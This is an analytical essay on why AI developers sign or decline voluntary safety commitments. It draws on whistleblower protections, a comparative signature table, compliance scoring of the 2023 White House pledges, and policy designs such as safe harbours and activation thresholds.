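On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about risks from advanced AI. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* lists the four commitments they wanted from developers. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that stop people from criticising them over risks. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism. Finally, they would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

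There is no evidence that any developer commented on a draft. OpenAI replied after publication, citing its anonymous hotline and safety committee and stressing the need to keep its technology confidential. Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not respond to Computer Weekly. No developer is known to have adopted all four principles. If that counts as refusal, the developers refused a text they had no known role in drafting, unlike Meta with the EU code. The employers' lack of support is unsurprising, since employees wrote the letter to restrain them.

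The last principle is the most demanding for a company, which would have to accept the publication of secrets it could not predict. Employees would often decide whether the internal process had failed. Some technology companies enforce confidentiality aggressively. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. A British MP said she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order that Meta had obtained to stop her disparaging the company. Meta responded that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

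Companies can also adopt part of such a text without endorsing it. The institute notes that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, which partly meets the first principle.

### The campaign for published whistleblowing policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has asked developers to publish the whistleblowing policies they already have, which is a much easier request to meet. AIWI's *AI Companies* names scholars and non-profits as its partners, and again there is no sign that a developer commented on the text. AIWI compared six developers, apparently in 2025. All six had disclosed that they had a policy, but only OpenAI had published its own, after revelations about its restrictive exit agreements. Some of the others may have published theirs since.

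AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing these policies, because they contain no trade secrets. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, which goes well beyond publishing a policy. The burden of publishing is therefore a poor explanation for why the five developers haven't published their policies.

The risk of lawsuits is a better explanation, at least for part of the request. AIWI wants a published policy to state clearly that it creates "individually enforceable rights". American employers usually disclaim such rights in their staff handbooks, with good reason. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employer could be bound by promises of job security in its manual unless it included a clear disclaimer. But a company that worried only about this could have published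 its policy with a disclaimer. The five companies may just have seen no need to answer a small non-profit.

### Employees' rights in 2026

SB 53, a California law that Anthropic endorsed, has given some employees a legal right to raise concerns since January 2026. The law is much narrower than the open letter.

| Subject | Open letter, 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Current and former employees | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
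| What they may report | Risk-related concerns | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of the law |
| Whom they may tell | The board, regulators and an independent organisation, or the public if no adequate process exists | The attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with power to act |
| Anonymous channel | Yes | Yes, inside the largest developers |

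Employees can sue to enforce these protections, so Anthropic's endorsement shows that a developer will sometimes support giving employees an enforceable claim against it. In 2024, however, Anthropic had asked California to narrow the whistleblower protections in SB 1047. Those protections also covered contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

The EU code for general-purpose AI is less strict. The Future of Life Institute quotes its safety chapter, which lists publishing a whistleblower policy on the company's website as one example of a healthy risk culture. A signer can therefore keep its policy private without clearly breaking the code. EU whistleblower law also covers breaches of the AI Act, whether or not a company has signed the code.

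### Why outright refusals are rare

Developers have been more willing to let other people make claims against them when a law backed those claims. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and most of the large developers signed the EU code, including its copyright chapter. They have been much less willing to create such claims voluntarily, probably because a statute also binds their rivals. Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain the difference, since an employee can also sue under a statute.

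In none of these cases is a developer documented to have helped write a rights charter from 2025 or 2026 and then declined to sign it. Less publicised examples may exist, but there are reasons to expect few. Employees and campaigners tend to write their demands without the companies. When rights holders and developers try to write a text together, as they did in the UK, the rights holders have valuable claims and little reason to settle for vague wording, while the developers have little reason to accept anything precise. The talks can then fail before anyone has to decide whether to sign.

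## Comparative evidence: who signed what, and whether signing changed conduct

Most of the refusals described so far fit more than one explanation. Following the same companies across several texts helps tell these explanations apart, because a developer that fears lawsuits should decline to sign different documents than a developer that wants to please Washington.

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and guarding the weights of unreleased models. Apple joined them in July 2024. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set its own limits for intolerable risk. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes their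 promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those limits.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code, general-purpose AI | EU labelling code, Section 1 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
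| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Mistral | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | – | – | Yes | – |
| xAI | – | Yes | One chapter | – | Yes | – |

A dash means only that the company is not on the list. The names come from the European Commission for the EU codes, the Prime Minister of Canada for the Paris Call, and press reports for the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also counts six signers.

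The ten companies gave 43 of 60 possible signatures, xAI accepted part of one text, and the remaining 16 signatures are absent. Meta's rejection of the EU code for general-purpose AI is the only case in which a company announced that it was refusing a whole text and gave reasons.

The table gives little support to the idea that helping to draft a text makes a company less likely to sign it. Meta tried to influence two of these texts, then refused to sign one and signed the other. Nvidia helped with the accord and signed it.

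### Testing the explanations

Only some developers' choices fit the idea that litigation exposure is the main reason for declining. If it were, developers would avoid specific texts with legal consequences and sign vague ones. Meta followed this pattern when it refused the EU code and, fourteen months later, wrote an accord with no penalties. Microsoft did the opposite, signing both EU codes, which support a law with heavy fines, but not the accord. Amazon also signed the longer code but not the accord.

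The ten companies gave the EU codes 14 of 20 possible full signatures, and gave the accord and the Paris Call 11. All ten eventually signed the Seoul commitments, even though these included a deadline and a promise to stop in extreme cases. The companies set their own limits, however, so it is hard to show that one has exceeded them. Fear of lawsuits may explain individual decisions, such as whether xAI accepted the copyright chapter, but not the overall pattern.

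Fear of precedent is no better an explanation for refusing to sign. When the Seoul commitments came out, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that they set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Those statements were a clear warning to any company worried about precedent, yet xAI and Meta both signed. California's SB 53 then turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. A year later all four signed the White House accord, which mentions turning its steps into law. Meta's authorship of the accord suggests that the companies may have thought a weak precedent would help them, in which case precedent was a reason to sign.

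If compliance cost explains who signs, companies should sign texts close to what they already do. The labelling code fits this prediction fairly well. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) writes on Google's behalf that the code aligns with its existing work on digital watermarks and on the C2PA standard, which Meta also supports. But Amazon did not sign, even though it is also on C2PA's steering committee.

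*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives a rough measure of how much each company was already doing before the general-purpose code. It scores each 2023 signer on its public record up to the end of 2024, about seven months before the code opened for signature. The four highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all signed the code. Amazon and Meta tied at 66.7%, but only Amazon signed. Cohere signed with a score of 43%, though its burden was probably lighter because it may have expected only the two shorter chapters to apply to its models. The tie between Amazon and Meta is stronger evidence, and it suggests that general unreadiness was not what stopped Meta. The code could still have been burdensome for Meta in ways the scores don't measure, such as its rules on copyright.

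A company that signs to please its own government should prefer that government's texts. Mistral, which is French, signed everything except the two American texts. All six signers of the accord are American, and four of them did not sign the Paris Call, nor did the US government. But five of the American companies in the table signed the whole EU code in 2025, a few months after the US mission to the EU had asked the Commission to withdraw a draft. They apparently cared more about their European customers than about irritating the US government.

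Seven of the ten companies signed either the accord or the Paris Call but not both, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, and Amazon signed neither. The signatories look like two camps, but this could easily be a coincidence. If six companies chosen at random had signed the accord and five chosen at random had signed the Paris Call, two or fewer would have signed both about 26% of the time.

Some of the companies that didn't sign may never have been asked. In July 2023, when the first companies made their commitments to the White House, xAI was just being announced, and neither it nor Mistral had released a model. Mistral and Cohere are not American and may never have heard about the accord before Trump posted it. There is no sign that anyone pressed Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or xAI to join the Paris Call, and they had little to gain from joining.

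All eleven absences outside the EU codes could therefore have occurred because the companies weren't invited or weren't interested in a pledge that offered little. The other five are from the EU codes. Meta and Nvidia did not sign the first, and Amazon, Nvidia and xAI did not sign the second. Including xAI's partial signature, four companies made six decisions that might need a more elaborate explanation, and only Meta and xAI have given one.

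### Explanations that these cases cannot separate

Six decisions are too few to choose between explanations that make similar predictions. Litigation exposure and compliance cost are the hardest to distinguish, because the general-purpose code is both the most demanding of these texts and the one with the clearest legal consequences. Some developers' decision not to publish their whistleblowing policies is weak evidence for the litigation explanation, because they were ignoring a small non-profit rather than turning down a government.

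Good relations with a government are also hard to separate from being invited to sign, since every company that signed the accord was presumably on good enough terms with the White House to be asked. Signalling is hard to separate from good relations too, because a company that signs to please a government is both sending a signal and maintaining a relationship.

A company may complain that a code goes further than the law because it fears setting a precedent or because it disagrees with parts of the code. If it only disagrees, it should object just to the clauses it thinks are wrong. Meta's refusal to sign even the transparency chapter therefore fits fear of precedent slightly better, but its willingness to sign the labelling code a year later fits disagreement.

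Counting more signatures would not help much, because a company's decisions are not independent of one another. Meta had already attacked the general-purpose code in July 2025, so its absence from the list in September 2026 added little new evidence.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to check whether signing changed what companies did. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the text. A company got a point on a question if something it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately scored all sixteen companies, giving 480 scores each. They agreed on 75.6%, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

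The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. Scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing of AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
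| Adversarial testing | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for the security of model weights differ because Wang and colleagues list Palantir, a data analytics company, among eleven companies with a score of zero, but give it full marks in their table. Model weight security is the weakest area on either figure.

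The strongest area is less impressive than it looks, partly because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and so got the points for watermarking without doing anything. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. All sixteen companies had reported on what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government.

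These scores measure what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require them to disclose anything. A company might protect its weights very well and have good reason not to explain how. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The researchers accepted any constructive step towards promises as vague as "advancing privacy".

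Most of the White House commitments that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so they placed no duties on a signer that released nothing better. In September, the White House changed the wording for the next eight companies to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

### What the scores cannot show

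Wang and colleagues did not score any companies that had not signed, so even perfect scores would not prove that signing changed anything. If similar companies would have scored 50% without making any commitments, signing added about 3 percentage points, but if they would have scored 20%, it added about 33. The researchers make the same point when they recommend that companies report whether a commitment led them to act differently.

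Companies that signed earlier scored higher, but this is weak evidence that signing improved their conduct. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, those that signed that September averaged 44.6%, and Apple, which signed ten months later, scored 13.3%. Two extra months to improve can hardly explain the 24-point gap between the first two groups, since both had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first companies' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

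They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the others. This is nearly the same finding, since the forum's six members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023, when the White House started with the developers that were already doing the most.

A review of the 2024 elections accord has similar limits. Twenty technology companies announced the accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, and the number of signers later rose to 27. They made eight promises about deceptive AI-generated election content, such as fake recordings of candidates. These included trying to detect it and being open about how they dealt with it. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), a review by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, had to rely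 largely on the companies' own accounts because the accord did not require standardized reports or outside verification. Signers could describe new labels and policies, but outsiders had little means of telling how well these worked.

Single incidents can at least show how little a signature constrains a company. X, Musk's social network, signed the accord. In July 2024 Musk reposted a video there that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, without repeating its creator's statement that it was a parody. X could reply that the accord made room for satire, and the promises were loose enough to support both that defense and the charge that X had broken them.

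Fake content also had less effect on the 2024 elections than many people had feared. The accord may have worked, but the danger may also have been exaggerated, or old-fashioned lies may have been cheaper.

### Evidence from the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments provide somewhat better evidence because they required signers to publish a safety framework by a set date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not, and all three published one in early February 2025, within about a week of the deadline, the Paris summit. The timing strongly suggests that they were responding to the deadline. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks that March, ten of them among the original sixteen signers.

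So the commitment probably affected when these companies published something, and perhaps whether they did. It is much less clear that the commitment changed how they developed models. Several frameworks left important thresholds undefined. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied to future models, and it promised a final version within three months but took six.

The White House commitments included a promise to "advance AI safety research", with no exact standard for what counted as keeping it. By contrast, anyone could check on the morning of the summit whether Microsoft had published a framework. Companies appear to respond more to promises that can be checked this way, and they were no less willing to sign them, contrary to what we would expect if litigation exposure deterred them.

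### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have compared signers with non-signers in other industries, which have more companies and regulators that collect data on all of them. The best-known example is Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association adopted in the late 1980s. The industry was trying to recover its reputation after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with local communities. At first no outside body checked whether they did, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

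In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed thousands of American factories over about ten years. They could compare members with non-members because factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals whether or not they belong to the programme. After adjusting for how toxic each chemical was and for the size and type of facility, they found that members polluted more than comparable non-members to begin with and improved more slowly after the programme started.

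The trade association could truthfully say that its members' pollution was falling, but pollution was falling across the whole industry, and faster among companies that had made no commitment. A study with no comparison group would have concluded that signing improved members' conduct.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger similarly estimated in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that Responsible Care raised participating plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The programme's reputation may have protected members from pressure to do more. But in a separate study, they found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own property and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people outside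 the company. Sharing good advice may therefore be enough to prevent explosions, but reducing pollution takes some form of pressure.

If the same holds for AI, signing should help most with problems that developers already want to solve, such as the theft of their model weights, and least where safety benefits outsiders and slows the company down. Weight security came last in the White House scores, which seems to contradict this, but those scores measure only what companies disclosed.

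The comparison is imperfect, partly because companies had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to a trade association, whereas AI developers choose each pledge separately. Responsible Care's members also polluted more than average, while the developers with the best safety records were among the first to sign the White House commitments. This makes the effect of an AI pledge even easier to overestimate, because the signers would have looked better than non-signers anyway.

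### Whether signers pay for broken promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most prominent test of whether a commitment changes conduct. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it did not have adequate safety measures ready for them. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it no longer promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Anthropic kept a much narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks from its models.

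Kaplan's reasoning matches the economic models of AI racing, and the original pledge was always open to this objection. The pledge was easy to keep in 2023, when the dangerous abilities it described seemed distant, and became harder to keep as they got closer.

Critics were not persuaded. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitment, among other things, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Hendrycks, who founded the centre, had advised xAI, an Anthropic rival, but some signers had no such connection.

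None of this seems to have hurt Anthropic much commercially or politically. After the change it signed the White House accord, the EU's labelling code and the Paris Call, so governments still wanted it as a signatory. Its share offering set a record, and the shares rose on the first day of trading. Anthropic may have lost customers or employees whose departure nobody reported, and lasting damage to its reputation for keeping promises might take years to appear.

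Some would dispute that Anthropic broke a promise, since the policy was its own and included a procedure for amending it, and the company announced the change. But Anthropic had also accepted the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model if it cannot keep the risks within limits, with no exception for what rivals are doing. A critic could argue that the new policy is inconsistent with that promise, and Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets each company set its own limits. No official body is responsible for settling the question.

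Other signers have also faced few consequences. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google disagreed, and the Commission and the White House have since accepted its signature on new texts. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework, and two months later it signed the EU code's safety chapter, which requires such a framework.

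If breaking a promise usually has such minor consequences, companies can expect to lose less from legal claims than many of their lawyers assume, and the risk of litigation is a weaker reason to refuse to sign. A signature would then also be weaker evidence about the company that gave it. However, the evidence covers only a few prominent companies over three years, and the first court judgment against a developer for breaking a safety pledge could quickly raise the expected losses.

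The criticism that does occur is uneven. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The revision drew far less attention than Anthropic's change ten months later, probably because OpenAI had never been as closely identified with a promise to pause. A developer comparing the two cases could conclude that the safest course is to promise less from the start.

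## Designs that would make signing rational

A company that has watched its rivals take criticism for ambitious promises may decide to promise less, but it could still be persuaded to sign. In the worked example, signing brought gains of 5 and losses of 6, so any change worth more than 1 would have been enough to make signing worthwhile. The table reworks those invented figures for three designs.

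| Design | What changes | Gains | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | −1 |
| Safe harbour | The chance of a claim falls from 2% to 0.5% | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | +2 |
| Signing by chapter | Expected claims halve, and the gains shrink a little | 4.5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | +0.5 |
| Activation threshold | The compliance cost falls from 2 to 0.5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 | +0.5 |

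Which design works depends on why the company refused. If the cost of 4 came from fear of setting a precedent rather than fear of lawsuits, protection from lawsuits would not help. Organisers who misjudge the reason could grant legal protection and still get no signatures.

### Safe harbours and presumptions of compliance

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Under a presumption of compliance, which is weaker, a court or regulator assumes that the company complied until someone shows otherwise.

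California legislators tried several levels of legal protection in one bill, SB 813. State-approved private bodies would certify AI models whose developers volunteered, and those developers would become harder to sue. In the March 2025 version, certification was a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, killing a pedestrian whose family then cannot sue the company or the developer.

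The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The bill stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that its sponsor, the organisation Fathom, planned to change the type of legal protection again. Under the law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 (text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm.

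The new clause would probably do too little to change a developer's decision, because courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards. In the worked example, the chance of a claim has to fall below 1.5% for signing to be worthwhile, and the clause would achieve that only if juries gave audits a lot of weight. California has until January 2028 to set its criteria for approving auditors, so evidence from actual cases will not come soon.

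Industry groups opposed even the generous version, which is hard to explain if developers mainly fear lawsuits. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet, which represents technology companies, worried that the certifying bodies would exclude industry. They may have been bargaining for a better bill, or they may have expected customers to demand the certificate even though the bill made it voluntary.

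Broad immunity leaves injured people to bear their own losses and gives developers less reason to look for dangers that the certifier didn't ask about. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards, and noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. In a similar case from online privacy, TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, settled Federal Trade Commission charges in 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

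The final California law lets developers pay their auditors as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This removes the direct financial reward for a favourable audit, but auditors may still hope to be hired again. In an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. A safe harbour for AI could copy this arrangement fairly easily.

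A safe harbour can also help to enforce the text. In the example, a certified company expects to lose 1 to claims and an uncertified one expects to lose 4, so losing the certificate would raise a company's expected losses by 3. Ignoring the text saves only 2 in compliance costs, so the company does better by keeping its promise if cheating would lose it the certificate more than two-thirds of the time. The signature might impress the public less if lawsuits became rarer, but signing would still be worthwhile as long as the reputation gain, which is 3 in the example, stayed above 1.

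### Signing by chapter

If a text has separable chapters, a company can sign it without the one that worries its lawyers. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the omitted chapter accounts for half of the legal risk, very little of the work and a tenth of the benefits. The copyright chapter that xAI refused roughly fits this description.

Separate chapters can also attract companies they don't strictly apply to. The European Commission lets a developer that doesn't make the most advanced models sign the safety chapter of the EU code for general-purpose AI, as long as it names the models it will apply the chapter to.

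Letting companies choose their chapters could have left the EU much worse off if many of them had used the option to skip the copyright chapter. Uneasy members of the European Parliament urged every provider to sign in full and warned against symbolic adherence, according to the CADE Project's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. xAI was the only large developer to sign just part of the code. The EU seems to have gained one signature on the code's longest chapter from the option and lost very little, unless xAI would otherwise have signed everything, which its public criticism makes doubtful.

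A company allowed to sign chapters separately could sign only the easiest one and then advertise itself as a signatory. The Commission limits this by listing xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter alone. A company that already plans to refuse one chapter could also try, during drafting, to get every unwelcome duty moved into it. Drafters can guard against this by fixing the subject of each chapter before they negotiate its contents.

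### Comply or explain

A company can also accept a whole text but publish a list of the clauses it doesn't follow, with its reasons. This lowers the risk of a deception claim, since it is hard to accuse a company of misleading people about a departure it has announced. It also saves the company from rejecting twenty acceptable clauses because of one it can't meet.

Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow the national code on how boards should operate or explain why they don't. The results have been mixed. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010) found that companies often gave generic reasons for departing from the code, or none, and that investors did little about it.

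Companies that decline to sign the EU code for general-purpose AI do something similar when they explain their own measures to the AI Office, but the public may never see those explanations. Google's published reservations did not exempt it from any clause.

An AI developer could abuse the method by listing so many exceptions that little remained of the text. Treaties often prevent this by prohibiting reservations to their central articles. A penalty for false explanations would also help. The EU has one for false answers to formal requests. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a developer that answers the AI Office with half-truths risks the same maximum fine as for breaching the Act. A purely voluntary pledge has no such penalty, so its organisers would have to rely on journalists and researchers to check the explanations.

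### Activation thresholds

An activation threshold suspends a promise until enough other companies have signed. It is useful when much of the compliance cost is business lost to less careful rivals. In the table, the tests cost 0.5, and the other 1.5 is the value of the customers who would leave for a developer that skipped the tests. If the main rivals are bound too, those customers have no better developer to switch to.

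Many treaties take effect only once enough countries have ratified them, but the main AI commitments made since 2023 have no such clause. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones that produced 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to back its entry into the World Trade Organization. The treaty banning nuclear tests has fared worse, never taking effect since it opened for signature in 1996, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several have refused.

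Organisers of an AI commitment would do better to have it take effect once, say, five of the seven largest developers sign than to require all seven, because no single company could then block it. However, two rivals could stay outside, and signatories would again lose some business to them.

A company could most easily abuse this design by signing a text that it expects never to take effect. The company would gain some of the 3 in reputation immediately and have no obligations. To discourage this, the text could impose some easy duties from the first day, such as publishing test results, and make only the demanding ones conditional.

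A threshold also carries antitrust risk. In the example, if the clause raised the chance of a 200 loss by only a quarter of a percentage point, the expected loss would rise by 0.5, which is enough to eliminate the gain.

### Antitrust clearance and guidance

Official guidance would set out which kinds of cooperation regulators consider lawful. Clearance would go further by protecting a particular agreement. Guidance would cost a government almost nothing, but private plaintiffs could still sue, so it would help most with joint testing and information sharing.

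Congress has offered stronger protection before. Since 1984, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture have faced ordinary rather than triple damages if a court later finds that the venture broke antitrust law. If the 200 at stake in the threshold example were a tripled award, ordinary damages would be about 67. The quarter-point of added risk would then cost 0.17 instead of 0.5, and signing would again produce a net gain, of 0.33. But the existing law covers research and production ventures, and would probably not cover an agreement about when to release a model.

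The Defense Production Act comes closer. It gives companies a legal defence for actions they take under voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. In 2020, federal officials used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An agreement among AI developers to pace their work might fit this model, although the administration would have to be willing to sponsor it.

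Under this design, the public gives up competition. Developers could agree on a "safety" test that only the largest of them can afford, or delay an expensive improvement that customers would have liked. American carmakers allegedly colluded to delay pollution controls in the 1960s. Requiring an official at every meeting and limiting the clearance to named activities would make such collusion harder, though officials who depend on companies for technical advice may not recognise when a safety argument is a pretext.

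### Expiry and revision clauses

An expiry date limits how far a company's practices can drift from the text it signed, and makes the text less useful as a precedent. In the variant where the precedent cost is 4 and claims cost nothing, an expiry clause that halved the precedent cost would change the result of signing from a loss of 1 to a gain of 1.

The EU code for general-purpose AI has no expiry date, but the European Commission says the AI Office will review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Signers can refuse new versions or withdraw, which should have reassured a company worried about where the code might lead, but Meta still refused to sign. Either Meta was worried about something else, or it thought refusing an updated code would be harder than refusing the original.

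A promise with an expiry date may lapse just when it becomes expensive to keep. Anthropic's promise to pause training had no fixed term, but the 2026 revision had much the same effect as expiry. A company could sign a text with an expiry date to look responsible during a share offering or a legislative debate, then let it run out. Each revision would also give companies another chance to ask for weaker terms.

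A notice period deals with part of this. A country that leaves the Paris climate agreement must wait a year before its withdrawal takes effect, so others have time to respond. A developer that had to give six months' notice could not drop a testing promise in the week before releasing a model.

### Confidential audits

Some developers might accept an outside inspection but not publication of the results, because they could reveal trade secrets, help attackers or supply quotations for a lawsuit. Under a confidential audit, the auditor reports to the company and perhaps to a regulator, while the public learns only that the audit took place. Accountants already examine cloud computing companies' security controls this way, and customers can usually read the full report only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

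Confidentiality doesn't keep a report out of court, since plaintiffs can generally demand relevant documents once a case is under way. If an audit found a danger and the company ignored it, the company would be much worse off than with no audit, so a lawyer might advise against even a confidential one. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2005 by barring the use of certain hospital safety reports in most lawsuits, but a rule like that would also deprive injured people of evidence.

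The public's loss depends on how much stays secret. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to let the government review advanced models under a voluntary arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or what thresholds apply. Keeping test results confidential protects secrets, but when the rules are confidential too, nobody outside can tell whether a company has broken them, so the companies' agreement to them should earn very little trust.

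Secret tests are also more likely to be flawed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. Outside researchers can't find the faults in a method they can't see. A company could also commission a narrow audit, pass it, and announce that independent experts had approved its model.

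California's SB 813 requires approved auditors to send the state yearly reports. Auditors may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is a reasonable compromise, and a commitment could apply the same rule to audits of models, with a public summary that always names the auditor and states the scope and main conclusion.

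### Benefits reserved for signers

A government can increase the benefits of signing instead of reducing the drawbacks. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signers "streamlined compliance", but this will attract more companies only if they can see that signers are treated differently from non-signers.

Government contracts would be a more visible incentive to sign. A government could buy AI systems only from signers, or give signers extra points when it compares bids. California has moved in this direction, though without requiring a signature. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the state now requires AI vendors seeking its contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content.

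Contracts would matter much less to a company that earns most of its revenue from advertising, as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU code. The design would therefore be least persuasive to Meta, whose refusal is the best documented.

If a government awards contracts for a signature alone, a careless developer has an incentive to sign and then ignore the text. Checking conduct avoids this, but a government that does so could drop the signature and write the requirements into the contract, where they would be enforceable. An administration could also use contracts to reward companies for political loyalty while citing safety, and established developers could lobby for conditions that small competitors can't meet.

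### Published drafting comments

The other designs make signing more attractive. Publishing companies' comments makes it more damaging to shape a text and then refuse to sign it. In the theory section's example, a company that drafted without signing gained 3, while one that did both gained 2. If publication made a company lose more than 1 in reputation for refusing a text it had visibly shaped, it would do better to sign.

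If that penalty is too large, it can keep a company from helping with the draft. Suppose that signing would lose the company 4 instead of 1, so that drafting and signing would leave it worse off by 1. If the penalty for walking away then rose above 3, the company's best choice would be to stay out of the drafting, and the drafters would lose its technical knowledge. Publication works best on companies that are already close to signing.

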